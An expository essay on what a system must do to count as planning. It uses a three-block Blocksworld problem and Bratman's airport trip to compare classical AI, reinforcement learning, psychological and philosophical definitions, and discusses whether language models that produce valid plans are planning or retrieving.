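# What a System Must Do to Count as Planning

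## Plans, planners and the question in dispute

*Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines planning as "the process of choosing a sequence of actions to achieve a goal". For more than fifty years, computer scientists have written programs to do this. The best-known kind, the classical planner, takes a formal description of the available actions, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now solve many of the same problems. Researchers who accept the same test results still disagree about whether these models plan, because they differ on what a system must do to count as planning.

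A problem with three blocks is enough to introduce the vocabulary and to show where the disagreement starts.

### A worked problem

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment: which block sits on which, which blocks are clear (not in the hand and with nothing on top), and whether the hand is empty. An action turns one state into another. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the hand can carry it out, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold in the last state.

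The rules below cover four actions. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave these rules to both language models and human volunteers in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Anything an action's rule does not mention stays the same.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty |
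| Put down X | Hand holds X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty | Hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; hand empty | Hand holds X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty | Hand holds X; Y clear |

In the problem itself, block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions produce it:

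| Step | Why the hand can do it now | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table, all clear |
| 3. Pick up B | B is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table; A and B clear |
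| 5. Pick up A | A is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C, B clear |
| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C: the goal holds |

In the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), Nau defines a valid plan formally. He writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from action a in state s, and leaves γ undefined when the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is applicable in the starting state s₀ if every action can be carried out in turn, meaning that the states γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂ and so on up to sₙ all exist. It solves the problem if sₙ is one of the goal states. A plan that meets both conditions is valid.

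A plan can therefore fail because one of its actions can't be carried out or because it doesn't reach the goal. A plan that opens with "pick up A" fails at the first step because C is on top of A, while one that stops after step 4 can be carried out in full but leaves A on the table. Validation software checks for both faults. The program in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) first parses each action to check that it is well formed, then checks that its preconditions hold in the current state, and finally checks whether the last state meets the goal. A correct plan need not be short. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 needlessly took a red block off a blue one and used six actions where four would have been enough, and the plan still counted as correct.

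All of this depends on assumptions that Nau lists: the world is finite and does not change on its own, there is only one actor, every action has a single predictable result, and the actor can observe the whole state. Most real environments violate at least one of them.

### Why the two halves of the goal interfere

The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and one approach is to achieve them one at a time. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, works through the attempt that begins with A on B. The hand moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. B then has to go onto C, but A is on B, so the hand must take A off, put it down, move B onto C, and stack A on B again. The resulting ten-action plan is valid, and removing the four actions that first put A on B and then take it off leaves the six-step plan.

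The opposite order also fails, as lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain. The hand can put B on C immediately, since both are clear. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the hand must undo "B on C" to free A.

The six-step plan avoids the trap by interleaving the subgoals. It starts on the first by freeing A, completes the second, and then returns to finish the first. Computer scientists call the problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose doctoral work in the early 1970s made it famous. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it.

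A system that outputs the six steps may not have thought ahead or taken the whole goal into account, even though the order of the steps makes sense only in light of that goal.

### Four systems with one output

The shortest valid plan for this problem has six actions, and no other valid plan is that short. Each of the three blocks has to move at least once, each move takes two actions, and any other order of moves forces some block to move twice. Very different systems can therefore produce exactly the same plan. Four such systems will serve as test cases.

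The search program has the rules, the starting state and the goal, and tries out actions in a model of the blocks before anything moves. At the start it can either unstack C or pick up B. The program computes the state each action would produce, then the states reachable from those with one more action, and so on, discarding any state it has already reached. Three blocks allow only 22 states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it. The program finds 2 new states after one action, then 3, 3, 5, 4 and 4 after each further action. The finished tower is among the last four, and the path that led to it is the six-step plan. Practical planners estimate the remaining distance to the goal to avoid examining every state, but they too generate possibilities and choose among them.

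The answer table is a stored list of problems with a plan beside each, and it contains no rules about blocks. Given the problem "C on A, B on the table; goal A on B on C", the system looks up the entry and prints the plan. A complete table is easy to make for three blocks. Ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways, any of which could be a starting point, so a complete table soon becomes impractical as blocks are added, and a partial one lacks plans for some problems.

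The fixed procedure always puts every block on the table, then builds the required towers from the bottom up. Here A and B are already on the table, so it first unstacks C and puts it down. It then puts B on C and A on B. These are the same six actions, and the procedure reaches them without comparing alternatives. Gupta and Nau show that this procedure yields a valid plan for every solvable problem in their version of Blocksworld, in time proportional to the size of the problem's description and with at most two moves per block. (Each of their moves is a lift and a placement, which count as two actions above.) The plan is not always the shortest. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The Sussman anomaly is not one of the hard cases, and a simple rule solves it in three moves.

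The language model receives the rules and the problem in English, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning ("C is in the way", "B has to be on C before A goes on top") and then prints the six steps. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, yields one token, which the software adds to the input for the next pass. If a model answers straight away, the first word of its plan comes out of one pass, and any thinking ahead must take place in the network's internal activations. A reasoning model first writes reasoning tokens, the text that precedes its final answer. Later passes take these as input, so the model can write down that C is now on the table and use that fact fifty tokens later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term latent planning for planning that happens in the activations and never appears in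 the text. Latent planning is hard to separate from written planning when a model is free to write out its reasoning. For this reason *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of how far ahead models can plan latently, avoided reinforcement learning, a kind of training that usually leaves room for a model to move its reasoning into intermediate tokens.

### Which of them planned?

A validator would accept the output of all four systems, since they all produce the same plan. But it tests only the plan, and textbooks define planning as a process. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) explains in its introduction that planning involves choosing and organizing actions that can achieve a goal. The plan's six steps don't show whether a system did any choosing.

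Planning can also occur without producing a workable plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave Blocksworld problems to 50 people, 11 of them proposed plans that could not be carried out. Those 11 people still planned, but they made mistakes. Similarly, a search program that runs out of memory halfway has done a lot of searching without producing a plan.

If planning is a process, the search program is the easiest to count as a planner, because it generated alternatives and chose one based on its consequences. The answer table is the hardest to count as one, because it only looks up a stored result. If any planning occurred, it was done by the person or program that filled in the entries.

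The fixed procedure is harder to classify. It solves new block problems and uses the goal to decide what to build, but its first phase is the same for every goal. It would take apart and rebuild a tower that was already in the right order. One could say that its inventor did the planning once, for all block problems, or that turning any new goal into a valid plan is all that planning requires. The facts about the procedure are not in doubt, so the disagreement is about what counts as planning.

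It is also unclear how the language model reaches its solution. The Sussman anomaly appears in textbooks and lecture notes, so the solution was very probably in the model's training data, which covers large parts of the web, and the model might be working much like the answer table. It might instead be following a recipe, as the fixed procedure does. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, examined the reasoning tokens of Google's Gemini models and found that on Blocksworld problems the model often used exactly that procedure's strategy of putting every block on the table first and then building the towers. Or the model might compare alternatives, either in the text it writes or in its activations. The same model could do each of these on different problems.

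Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes HACKER, an early mixed system he built to study how practice improves problem-solving. HACKER kept a library of procedures indexed by the type of problem they suited. It tried the library first and wrote a new procedure only if nothing there applied. An observer who saw only its finished plans could not have told whether a procedure came from the library or was newly written.

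### How the dispute arose

The present argument dates from 2022, when papers were reporting that language models could reason without special training. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought most of the evidence was anecdotal. That summer his group tested GPT-3 on problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and it did poorly. GPT-4 later solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, but almost none after the researchers replaced the meaningful names. Kambhampati concluded in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the models perform "a form of universal approximate retrieval", assembling plausible answers from patterns in their training text, and that observers mistake this for planning.

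The scores have since changed a great deal. Corrêa and colleagues, whose tests include models released as late as 2026, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated competition problems, against 234 for the best classical planner they ran. They think the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". That is a reasonable reading if the test is whether the plans are valid, but it does not answer Kambhampati's original question of how the plans come about.

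Other researchers have studied different questions under the name "planning". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked inside networks for a representation of a future word that shapes the words before it. Their tasks involved no blocks or list of actions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 questions about planning problems and found that two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. The first, judging whether an action is possible and what it leads to (can the hand pick up A now?), improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, judging what is reachable and what every valid plan must pass through (does C have to come off A at some point?), hardly improved. Two groups could therefore test the same models for "planning",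 reach opposite conclusions, and both be right about what they had measured.

Six criteria recur in these arguments. People often combine them, and Kambhampati's column draws on at least three.

- A system plans if it produces valid plans, by whatever means.
- A system plans only if it also succeeds on unfamiliar problems, where stored answers and known patterns are of little help.
- A system plans only if the goal shapes the earlier steps, so that a different goal would have led to different steps on the way.
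- A system plans only if it searches, which means generating alternatives, evaluating them and choosing among them.
- A system plans only if it comes with guarantees that its plans are valid and that it will find one where one exists.
- A system plans only if it commits itself to a plan and lets that plan govern what it does next.

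## How AI, psychology and philosophy define planning

Most of the six criteria come from definitions that predate language models and that researchers wrote for other purposes, such as getting a robot to move boxes or explaining what an intention is. Applying these definitions to a single trip shows where they differ, though they overlap enough to look interchangeable.

The trip comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman is staying at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, but he still has to get to the airport. A limousine leaves in the afternoon, when he has arranged to meet an old friend, so he must take a cab or a bus afterwards. Suppose he chooses a cab at six o'clock.

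### Finding a sequence of actions

Classical AI took its idea of planning partly from the study of people. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve problems the way people do. They thought people often use means-ends analysis. A person compares the present situation with the desired one, picks an action that would reduce the difference and, if something blocks that action, treats the obstacle as a new problem. In one of their examples, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which driving would reduce. But the car needs a new battery, so the parent has to get one from a repair shop, and needs a telephone to tell the shop.

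Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, built the same strategy into a program for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A STRIPS problem consists of an initial world model (a set of logical formulas describing the situation), a set of operators and a goal. Each operator has a precondition, a list of formulas to add to the model and a list to delete, much like the table of block-moving rules above. The program first tries to prove that the goal already follows from the model. If the proof fails, the program uses the unfinished part to identify what is missing and looks for an operator that would supply it. That operator's precondition then becomes a subgoal.

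In the trip example, the goal is for Bratman to be in San Francisco. The flight would get him there, but he must be at the airport to take it. A cab would get him to the airport, and he only has to be at the hotel to take it, which he is. The program therefore finds the flight before the cab, although he will take the cab first. Fikes and Nilsson strictly separate this search from action. Applying an operator changes only the model, and the robot moves later, when it executes the corresponding routine.

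The add and delete lists avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a cab ride to the airport doesn't move the hotel. An earlier program at the institute, by Cordell Green, planned by logical proof alone, and because of the frame problem it could solve only trivial cases. Fikes and Nilsson instead assumed that an operator changes nothing outside its lists. Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they called this solution "vague and flawed", although most research on automatic planning had relied on their framework for years.

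*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) gives the current form of the definition. A solution is a valid plan, as defined above, and each action also has a cost. The definition doesn't cover the activity of choosing and organizing actions, only the resulting plan.

That omission has been useful because it let researchers compare planners of the 1990s on the same problems, even though some extracted plans from graphs, some translated the problem into a Boolean formula and others searched forward through the states. The omission also means that a solver need not search. Katz and colleagues class the fixed Blocksworld procedure as a generalized policy. Such policies have their own subfield of planning research, but Katz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about planning as a whole from problems that these policies can solve.

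### Computing with a model

Reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn from reward. An agent typically learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. In this field, planning in the broad sense is any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. A model here is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and the agent's action.

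The definition makes it possible to say exactly how planning relates to learning by trial and error. Many agents store a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and acts well afterwards. A standard rule, Q-learning, revises the estimate after a step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent is learning when it applies this rule to a step it has taken, and planning when it applies the rule to a step its model has simulated.

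Suppose Bratman values taking the bus to the airport at 8 and taking a cab at 7.8, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. He imagines taking the bus in Sunday traffic. The ride has a reward of −3, and he arrives late, in a state whose best action is worth 6. The new value of the bus is 8 + 0.1 × (−3 + 6 − 8) = 7.5, so he now prefers the cab. That one imagined ride counts as planning, even though he has not put any actions in order.

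After each real step, a simple agent called Dyna-Q updates one value from what happened, then uses the same rule to update several more from steps that its model simulates. In a maze with 47 positions, an agent without simulated steps took about 25 runs to learn a near-optimal route. An agent with five simulated steps for every real one took about five runs, and one with fifty took three.

Dyna-Q improves its value estimates in the background, often for states other than the one it is in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) distinguishes using a model during training from decision-time planning, in which an agent selects its immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans at decision time by running a tree search through its model before it moves.

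Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent without an explicit model could plan. The usual definition of planning requires such a model, so they dropped that requirement. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. One could object that anything able to predict consequences is already a model, in which case they have relaxed only the demand that the model be a separate, identifiable component.

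### Simulation and control in psychology

Many psychologists now define planning in nearly the same way. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. One of its first examples is the logistics of a trip. Under this definition, a traveller who takes a cab only because cabs have worked out before has made a model-free choice and has not planned.

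The definition is part of an effort to explain how people manage to choose well. A person with K options at each of N steps has Kᴺ possible sequences, so three options at each of ten steps give 59,049, far too many to imagine one by one. Researchers therefore mostly model people as searching a tree of possibilities and try to work out which branches people skip. Because researchers can't observe planning, they fit competing models to people's choices and see which model predicts them best.

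Brain recordings give somewhat more direct evidence. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe rapid sequences of simulated steps, 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, and a slower process, taking about 800 milliseconds per state, that is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. Such simulation can happen while a person is choosing, when a reward arrives, or during rest between trials. If simulation during rest counts as planning, people plan partly as Dyna-Q does, and a definition that begins with making a decision is too narrow.

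An older psychological account focused more on action. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a reply to behaviourists, who explained behaviour through links between stimulus and response. In the first chapter, *Images and Plans*, they side with psychologists such as Edward Tolman, who held that a rat in a maze builds an internal map. But they also accept Edwin Guthrie's objection that in Tolman's theory the rat is "left buried in thought", because knowing where the food is does not explain why the rat goes there.

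Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a sequence of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. Its basic unit is a loop they named TOTE, for Test-Operate-Test-Exit. For example, someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush, strikes if it isn't, checks again and stops when it is. This loop can be one operation in a larger loop, such as building a shelf.

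A plan of this kind can be very sketchy. In one of their examples, a person brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch. The person only needs to name the activity at that point, and can leave details such as reading, writing and finding a stamp until they sit down to do it. AI researchers later built planners that work in a similar way. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, the subject of *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, begins with a one-step plan that amounts to "solve the given goal" and expands it into more and more detailed actions.

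The two psychological definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. A well-practised routine for packing a suitcase is a Plan by Miller, Galanter and Pribram's definition, because it has a hierarchy that controls the order of operations. But someone who follows the routine without imagining alternatives is not planning by Kuperwajs and colleagues' definition.

### Settling what to do in advance

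Bratman (1987) studied intention by starting with intentions about the future, such as the intention to fly home on Sunday, and asking what they do for the people who have them. This differs from explaining intention entirely through desire and belief, as when a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. Deciding in advance is useful partly because deliberation takes time, and there may not be enough of it later. It also helps people coordinate. Bratman's spouse, for example, can arrange to meet his flight only if he has settled on one.

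Such intentions belong to partial plans. His intention to fly on Sunday settles one question and leaves others open, but it affects how he answers them. He now needs a way to get to the airport, and his intention and other plans together rule out some of the options. The limousine would get him there, but it conflicts with his plan to meet his friend, so he does not weigh it against the rest. He compares only the cab and the bus on speed, convenience and cost. Once he has decided on the cab, that plan will normally lead him to take it at six o'clock.

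For this to work, Bratman argues, plans must meet certain norms. Consistency requires that a person could carry out all their plans together if their beliefs were true. Means-end coherence requires them to fill in the details in time. If Bratman still has no idea on Sunday evening how he will reach the airport, his plan has a fault, though the same gap was harmless on Wednesday. Stability requires some reluctance to reconsider a plan once it is made. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman treats these requirements as part of what plans are and considers a person who disregards them incompetent.

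Stability can make it reasonable to carry out a plan that a person would reasonably have abandoned after reconsidering it. Suppose that on Sunday Bratman learns of a new shuttle that is slightly cheaper than the cab he plans to take. If he reconsidered, he would rightly switch. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, which could outweigh the savings, so it can be reasonable to take the cab. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs, which leaves no general reason to act on it if those beliefs prove wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison hides the value of leaving a decision alone. He does not expect people to work out each time whether reconsidering is worthwhile, since that would itself be a form of reconsidering. They mostly rely on habits, and he judges a habit by how well it serves them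 in the long run.

Other philosophers doubt that these norms have any force of their own. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny developed a challenge on which a concern for coherence can look like mere "psychic tidiness". If Bratman has good reason to catch the flight, he already has reason to find a way to the airport, and it is unclear what a separate norm adds. In his reply, *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why the norms should bind in a particular case. He also argues that they track what it takes for a planning agent to govern itself, both at a given moment and over time. The sceptics question whether it is irrational not to use plans in the way he describes, so people may still use them that way even if the sceptics are right.

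In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the account into a design for an artificial agent. They objected that AI planners typically worked as if the world would not change while they computed. In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and an override lets through conflicting options important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. The agent would act on a plan that was still partial, whereas NOAH had used partial plans only as stages on the way to a complete one. The paper uses "plan" only for plans the agent has adopted, and calls a procedure the agent merely knows about a "recipe".

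### What counts as planning the trip

| Part of the trip | Classical AI | Reinforcement learning | Mental simulation | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to fly home on Sunday | Supplies the goal | Planning only if he uses a model to choose the day | Planning only if he imagines alternatives | Planning: it settles a question |
| Dismissing the limousine because of the friend | Part of finding a plan, if seeing the friend is in the goal | Planning only if a model predicts the clash | Planning only if he imagines the clash | Planning: his plans filter the options |
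| Imagining the cab and the bus | One way to find a plan | Planning | Planning, if he chooses on that basis | Deliberation that fills in a plan |
| The sequence "cab, then flight" | The solution | One course of action a policy might produce | The course of action he selects | A recipe until he adopts it |
| Taking the cab at six without thinking again | Execution | Acting on a policy | Not planning | A plan controlling conduct |

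The classical definition specifies a problem and what counts as a solution. The criteria of valid plans and guarantees belong with this definition. Reinforcement learning and the psychology of simulation define planning as a process, and the search criterion is closest to their definitions. Bratman treats having a plan as a state of mind that shapes later thought and action, and the commitment criterion is his.

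Any of these can occur without the others. A traveller who adopts a workable itinerary from a travel agent has a valid plan and is committed to it in Bratman's sense, but has simulated nothing. Another person might spend an evening imagining different routes to Lisbon and become better at judging them. That is enough for planning in reinforcement learning, even though this person has no intention or plan to go.

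The definitions also differ on when planning ends. Fikes and Nilsson faced a version of Bratman's stability problem when Shakey began to carry out its plans, because its actions often had results that the program hadn't predicted. They wrote an execution monitor that worked out, for each point in a plan, which facts had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. If the friend drove Bratman to the airport, such a monitor would detect that he was already there and skip the cab. If the cab failed to come, it would try that step again. The monitor triggered replanning only when it could use no part of the old plan, because Fikes and Nilsson assumed that replanning takes a lot of work. Bratman defends stability for much the same reason. But Fikes and Nilsson's monitor was a separate program that took over once planning had finished, whereas Bratman counts keeping to a plan, or dropping it for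 good reason, as part of having one.

A language model that outputs "cab at six, then the flight" has solved the classical planning problem if those steps would work. To tell whether it planned in the sense used in reinforcement learning or psychology, researchers have to know what computation produced the answer. To tell whether it planned in Bratman's sense, they need evidence of what it does afterwards, such as how it responds when someone offers it a seat in the afternoon limousine.

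## The view that producing valid plans is enough

Under the most permissive of the six criteria, a language model that answers "cab at six, then the flight" has planned if those steps would get the traveller home, regardless of how the model arrived at them.

The case for this view begins with the usefulness of valid plans, however they are produced. A haulage firm needs routes that its drivers can follow, and a valid plan delivers the same parcels whether it comes from an obscure process or a textbook algorithm. Planning researchers have also judged their own programs largely by results. The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, runs every entrant on the same new problems, with the same hardware and the same time and memory limits, as Katz and colleagues describe. Someone who accepts these scores for classical programs but insists on looking inside a language model must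 explain why the two should be treated differently. We don't need to examine a colleague's brain to agree that she planned a conference. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind similarly judged planning in game-playing networks by what the networks could do.

### Checking a plan and scoring a planner

The criterion is also easy to apply, because a computer can check a plan one action at a time. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), treat a state as a set of facts, and each action deletes some facts and adds others. In the three-block problem, the starting set contains "C on A", "C clear", "hand empty" and three facts about where A and B are. The action "unstack C from A" requires only the first three. The validator confirms that they are in the set, replaces them with "hand holds C" and "A clear", and checks the second action against the new set. After the sixth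 action, it checks that the set contains "A on B" and "B on C". The work grows with the length of the plan, regardless of how many other plans are possible. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL, a standard validation program, to check every plan in their tests, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

Checking that a plan is the shortest is much harder than checking that it is valid, because it means showing that no shorter plan exists. In the competition's optimal track, the organizers therefore have to trust the planner's guarantee, and they disqualify an entrant that returns a longer plan. Judging by results alone works best when any valid plan is acceptable.

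The usual score there is coverage, the number of problems for which a planner returns a valid plan. It gives no partial credit, so a 200-action plan that fails at the last action scores zero. Coverage also depends on the time and memory allowed. Corrêa and colleagues gave each classical planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and a planner that ran out of either scored zero on that problem, just as it would have for an invalid plan. Because coverage ignores plan quality, the competition has a second score, which divides the cost of the best plan any entrant found by the cost of the entrant's own. A planner that built the three-block tower in ten actions would score 6/10 if a rival found the six-action plan, though both plans would count equally toward coverage.

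### A machine with every answer stored

The standard objection to judging by results comes from philosophy of mind. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking. Its programmers list every exchange that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one party's remarks make sense. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it narrows the list to exchanges that begin with those three sentences and repeats the process.

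This machine can respond sensibly to anything said to it, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but only by copying their moves. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

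He was writing about intelligence in general, but the answer table for block problems is the same kind of machine. If it holds a valid plan for every problem in a test, its coverage is perfect.

Block's machine is a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is, so it only has to be possible in principle. Objecting that nobody could build it doesn't rescue the claim, even though Block estimated that an hour of conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ exchanges, more than the number of particles in the universe. A defender could also require a system to succeed without an explosion in the resources it uses. Block answered that this is a condition on the system's internal workings and so concedes his point. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is decisive, not the nature of its processes.

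The view can be held in a stronger or a weaker form. In the stronger form, planning is the production of valid plans, so a complete answer table counts as planning, and a defender has to accept that or give up the definition. In the weaker form, valid plans are good evidence of planning but don't define it. Evidence only has to be reliable for systems that can exist, so a table too large to build doesn't threaten this form of the view.

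### The argument over universal plans

AI researchers had their own dispute in the 1980s over whether anyone could build such a lookup table. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies a reaction for each situation the robot might meet on its way to a goal. A program works out the reactions in advance. In one of his examples, a baby keeps knocking blocks over, so any fixed sequence of steps soon becomes useless. A robot with a universal plan can continue because it chooses each action based on where the blocks are now.

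Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which excludes the action "stop and think". A robot with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, and if it can combine any of *a* actions, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store one. A circuit with *g* gates can be wired in at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) ways, so there are enough circuits for all the plans only if *g* is on the order of 2ⁿ, which is about a million gates for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40.

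The calculation shows that most universal plans need enormous circuits, but not that the useful ones do. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an enormous circuit. Real tasks have structure that a system can exploit. In Blocksworld, for example, the standard description of five blocks uses 41 facts, each true or false, which allows 2,199,023,255,552 combinations, but only 866 of them can occur, according to Linköping University's *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018).

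Ginsberg had posed the challenge of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. A circuit of 152 gates decides what to do, using a simulated visual system that can find a block by its label and keep track of a few marked points. To copy a stack, Blockhead finds the bottom block of the model, looks for another block with the same label, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes on to the next label up. Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which he estimated could stand in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, configurations, and it acts correctly in all of them. A validator would accept Blockhead's moves, but Chapman didn't consider this planning. In his view, Pengi, the earlier program whose design Blockhead shares, used no plans at all.

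Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans differently, describing them in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* as stored reactions to classes of situations, which use more space to save time. Jonsson and Bäckström later made this trade-off exact. They showed that, for some families of problems, no universal plan that is both small and fast can reach the goal from every state where that is possible, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Either property alone is easy to get. A huge table arranged as a decision tree gives its answers quickly. A small program can work out a shortest plan from scratch at every step and output only the first action, although this may take extremely long. That program is a classical planner, but judged only by its outputs, it is as much a universal plan as the table.

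### How big the table would be

The arrangements of n blocks are simple to count when the hand is empty. Lay the blocks out in a row, which can be done in n! ways, and cut the row into k stacks at k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. The order of the stacks on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of stacks gives

N(n) = Σ (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k = 1 to n,

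where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. Three blocks give 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 arrangements, as the search program found earlier. For five the formula gives 501. There are another 5 × 73 states with one block in the hand and four on the table, and the total matches Linköping University's 866. Ten blocks give 58,941,091.

A complete table needs an entry for every pair of start and goal, so its size is the square of N(n). For ten blocks, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, needs a little over 1,000 GiB of memory, so to hold this table it would have to store about 3,000 entries in every byte.

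But a table could be much smaller. Katz and colleagues warn that problem generators often produce problems that differ only in the names of the objects. These problems can share an entry if the system renames the blocks before looking up the plan and changes the names back afterwards. The last column below shows how many entries remain.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal | Pairs that differ in more than names |
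|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 | 29 |
| 5 | 501 | 251,001 | 2,111 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 4.4 × 10²² |
| 477 | about 10¹⁰⁸⁸ | about 10²¹⁷⁷ | about 10¹¹⁰⁵ |

Ten blocks are therefore too few to rule out that a system is looking up stored plans. Any ten-block problem can be solved in at most 40 actions, so at one byte per action the reduced table would take up less than 40 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. Five blocks are far too few, and according to Corrêa and colleagues, the widely used PlanBench collection has no Blocksworld problem with more than five. With twenty blocks, even the reduced table is too large for any data centre to store. Corrêa and colleagues generated problems with up to 477 blocks, and a full table for that size would have far more entries than Block's conversation machine.

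### What else would pass

Reliable success on large, varied Blocksworld problems rules out a table of complete answers, but not a fixed procedure that puts every block on the table and then builds the towers. That procedure takes only a few lines of code. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, report programs that produce near-optimal plans for ten thousand blocks in a second. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, solved 29 of their 45 Blocksworld problems. The fixed procedure would have solved all 45, so judging by Blocksworld coverage alone would rank it above a competition winner, even though it compares no alternatives.

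Someone who finds that absurd could require shorter plans. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a proof by Selman that, under a similar assumption from complexity theory, no small and fast universal plan can always find the shortest plan, even in Blocksworld. But this requirement would also disqualify planners that accept any valid plan, the kind usually evaluated by coverage.

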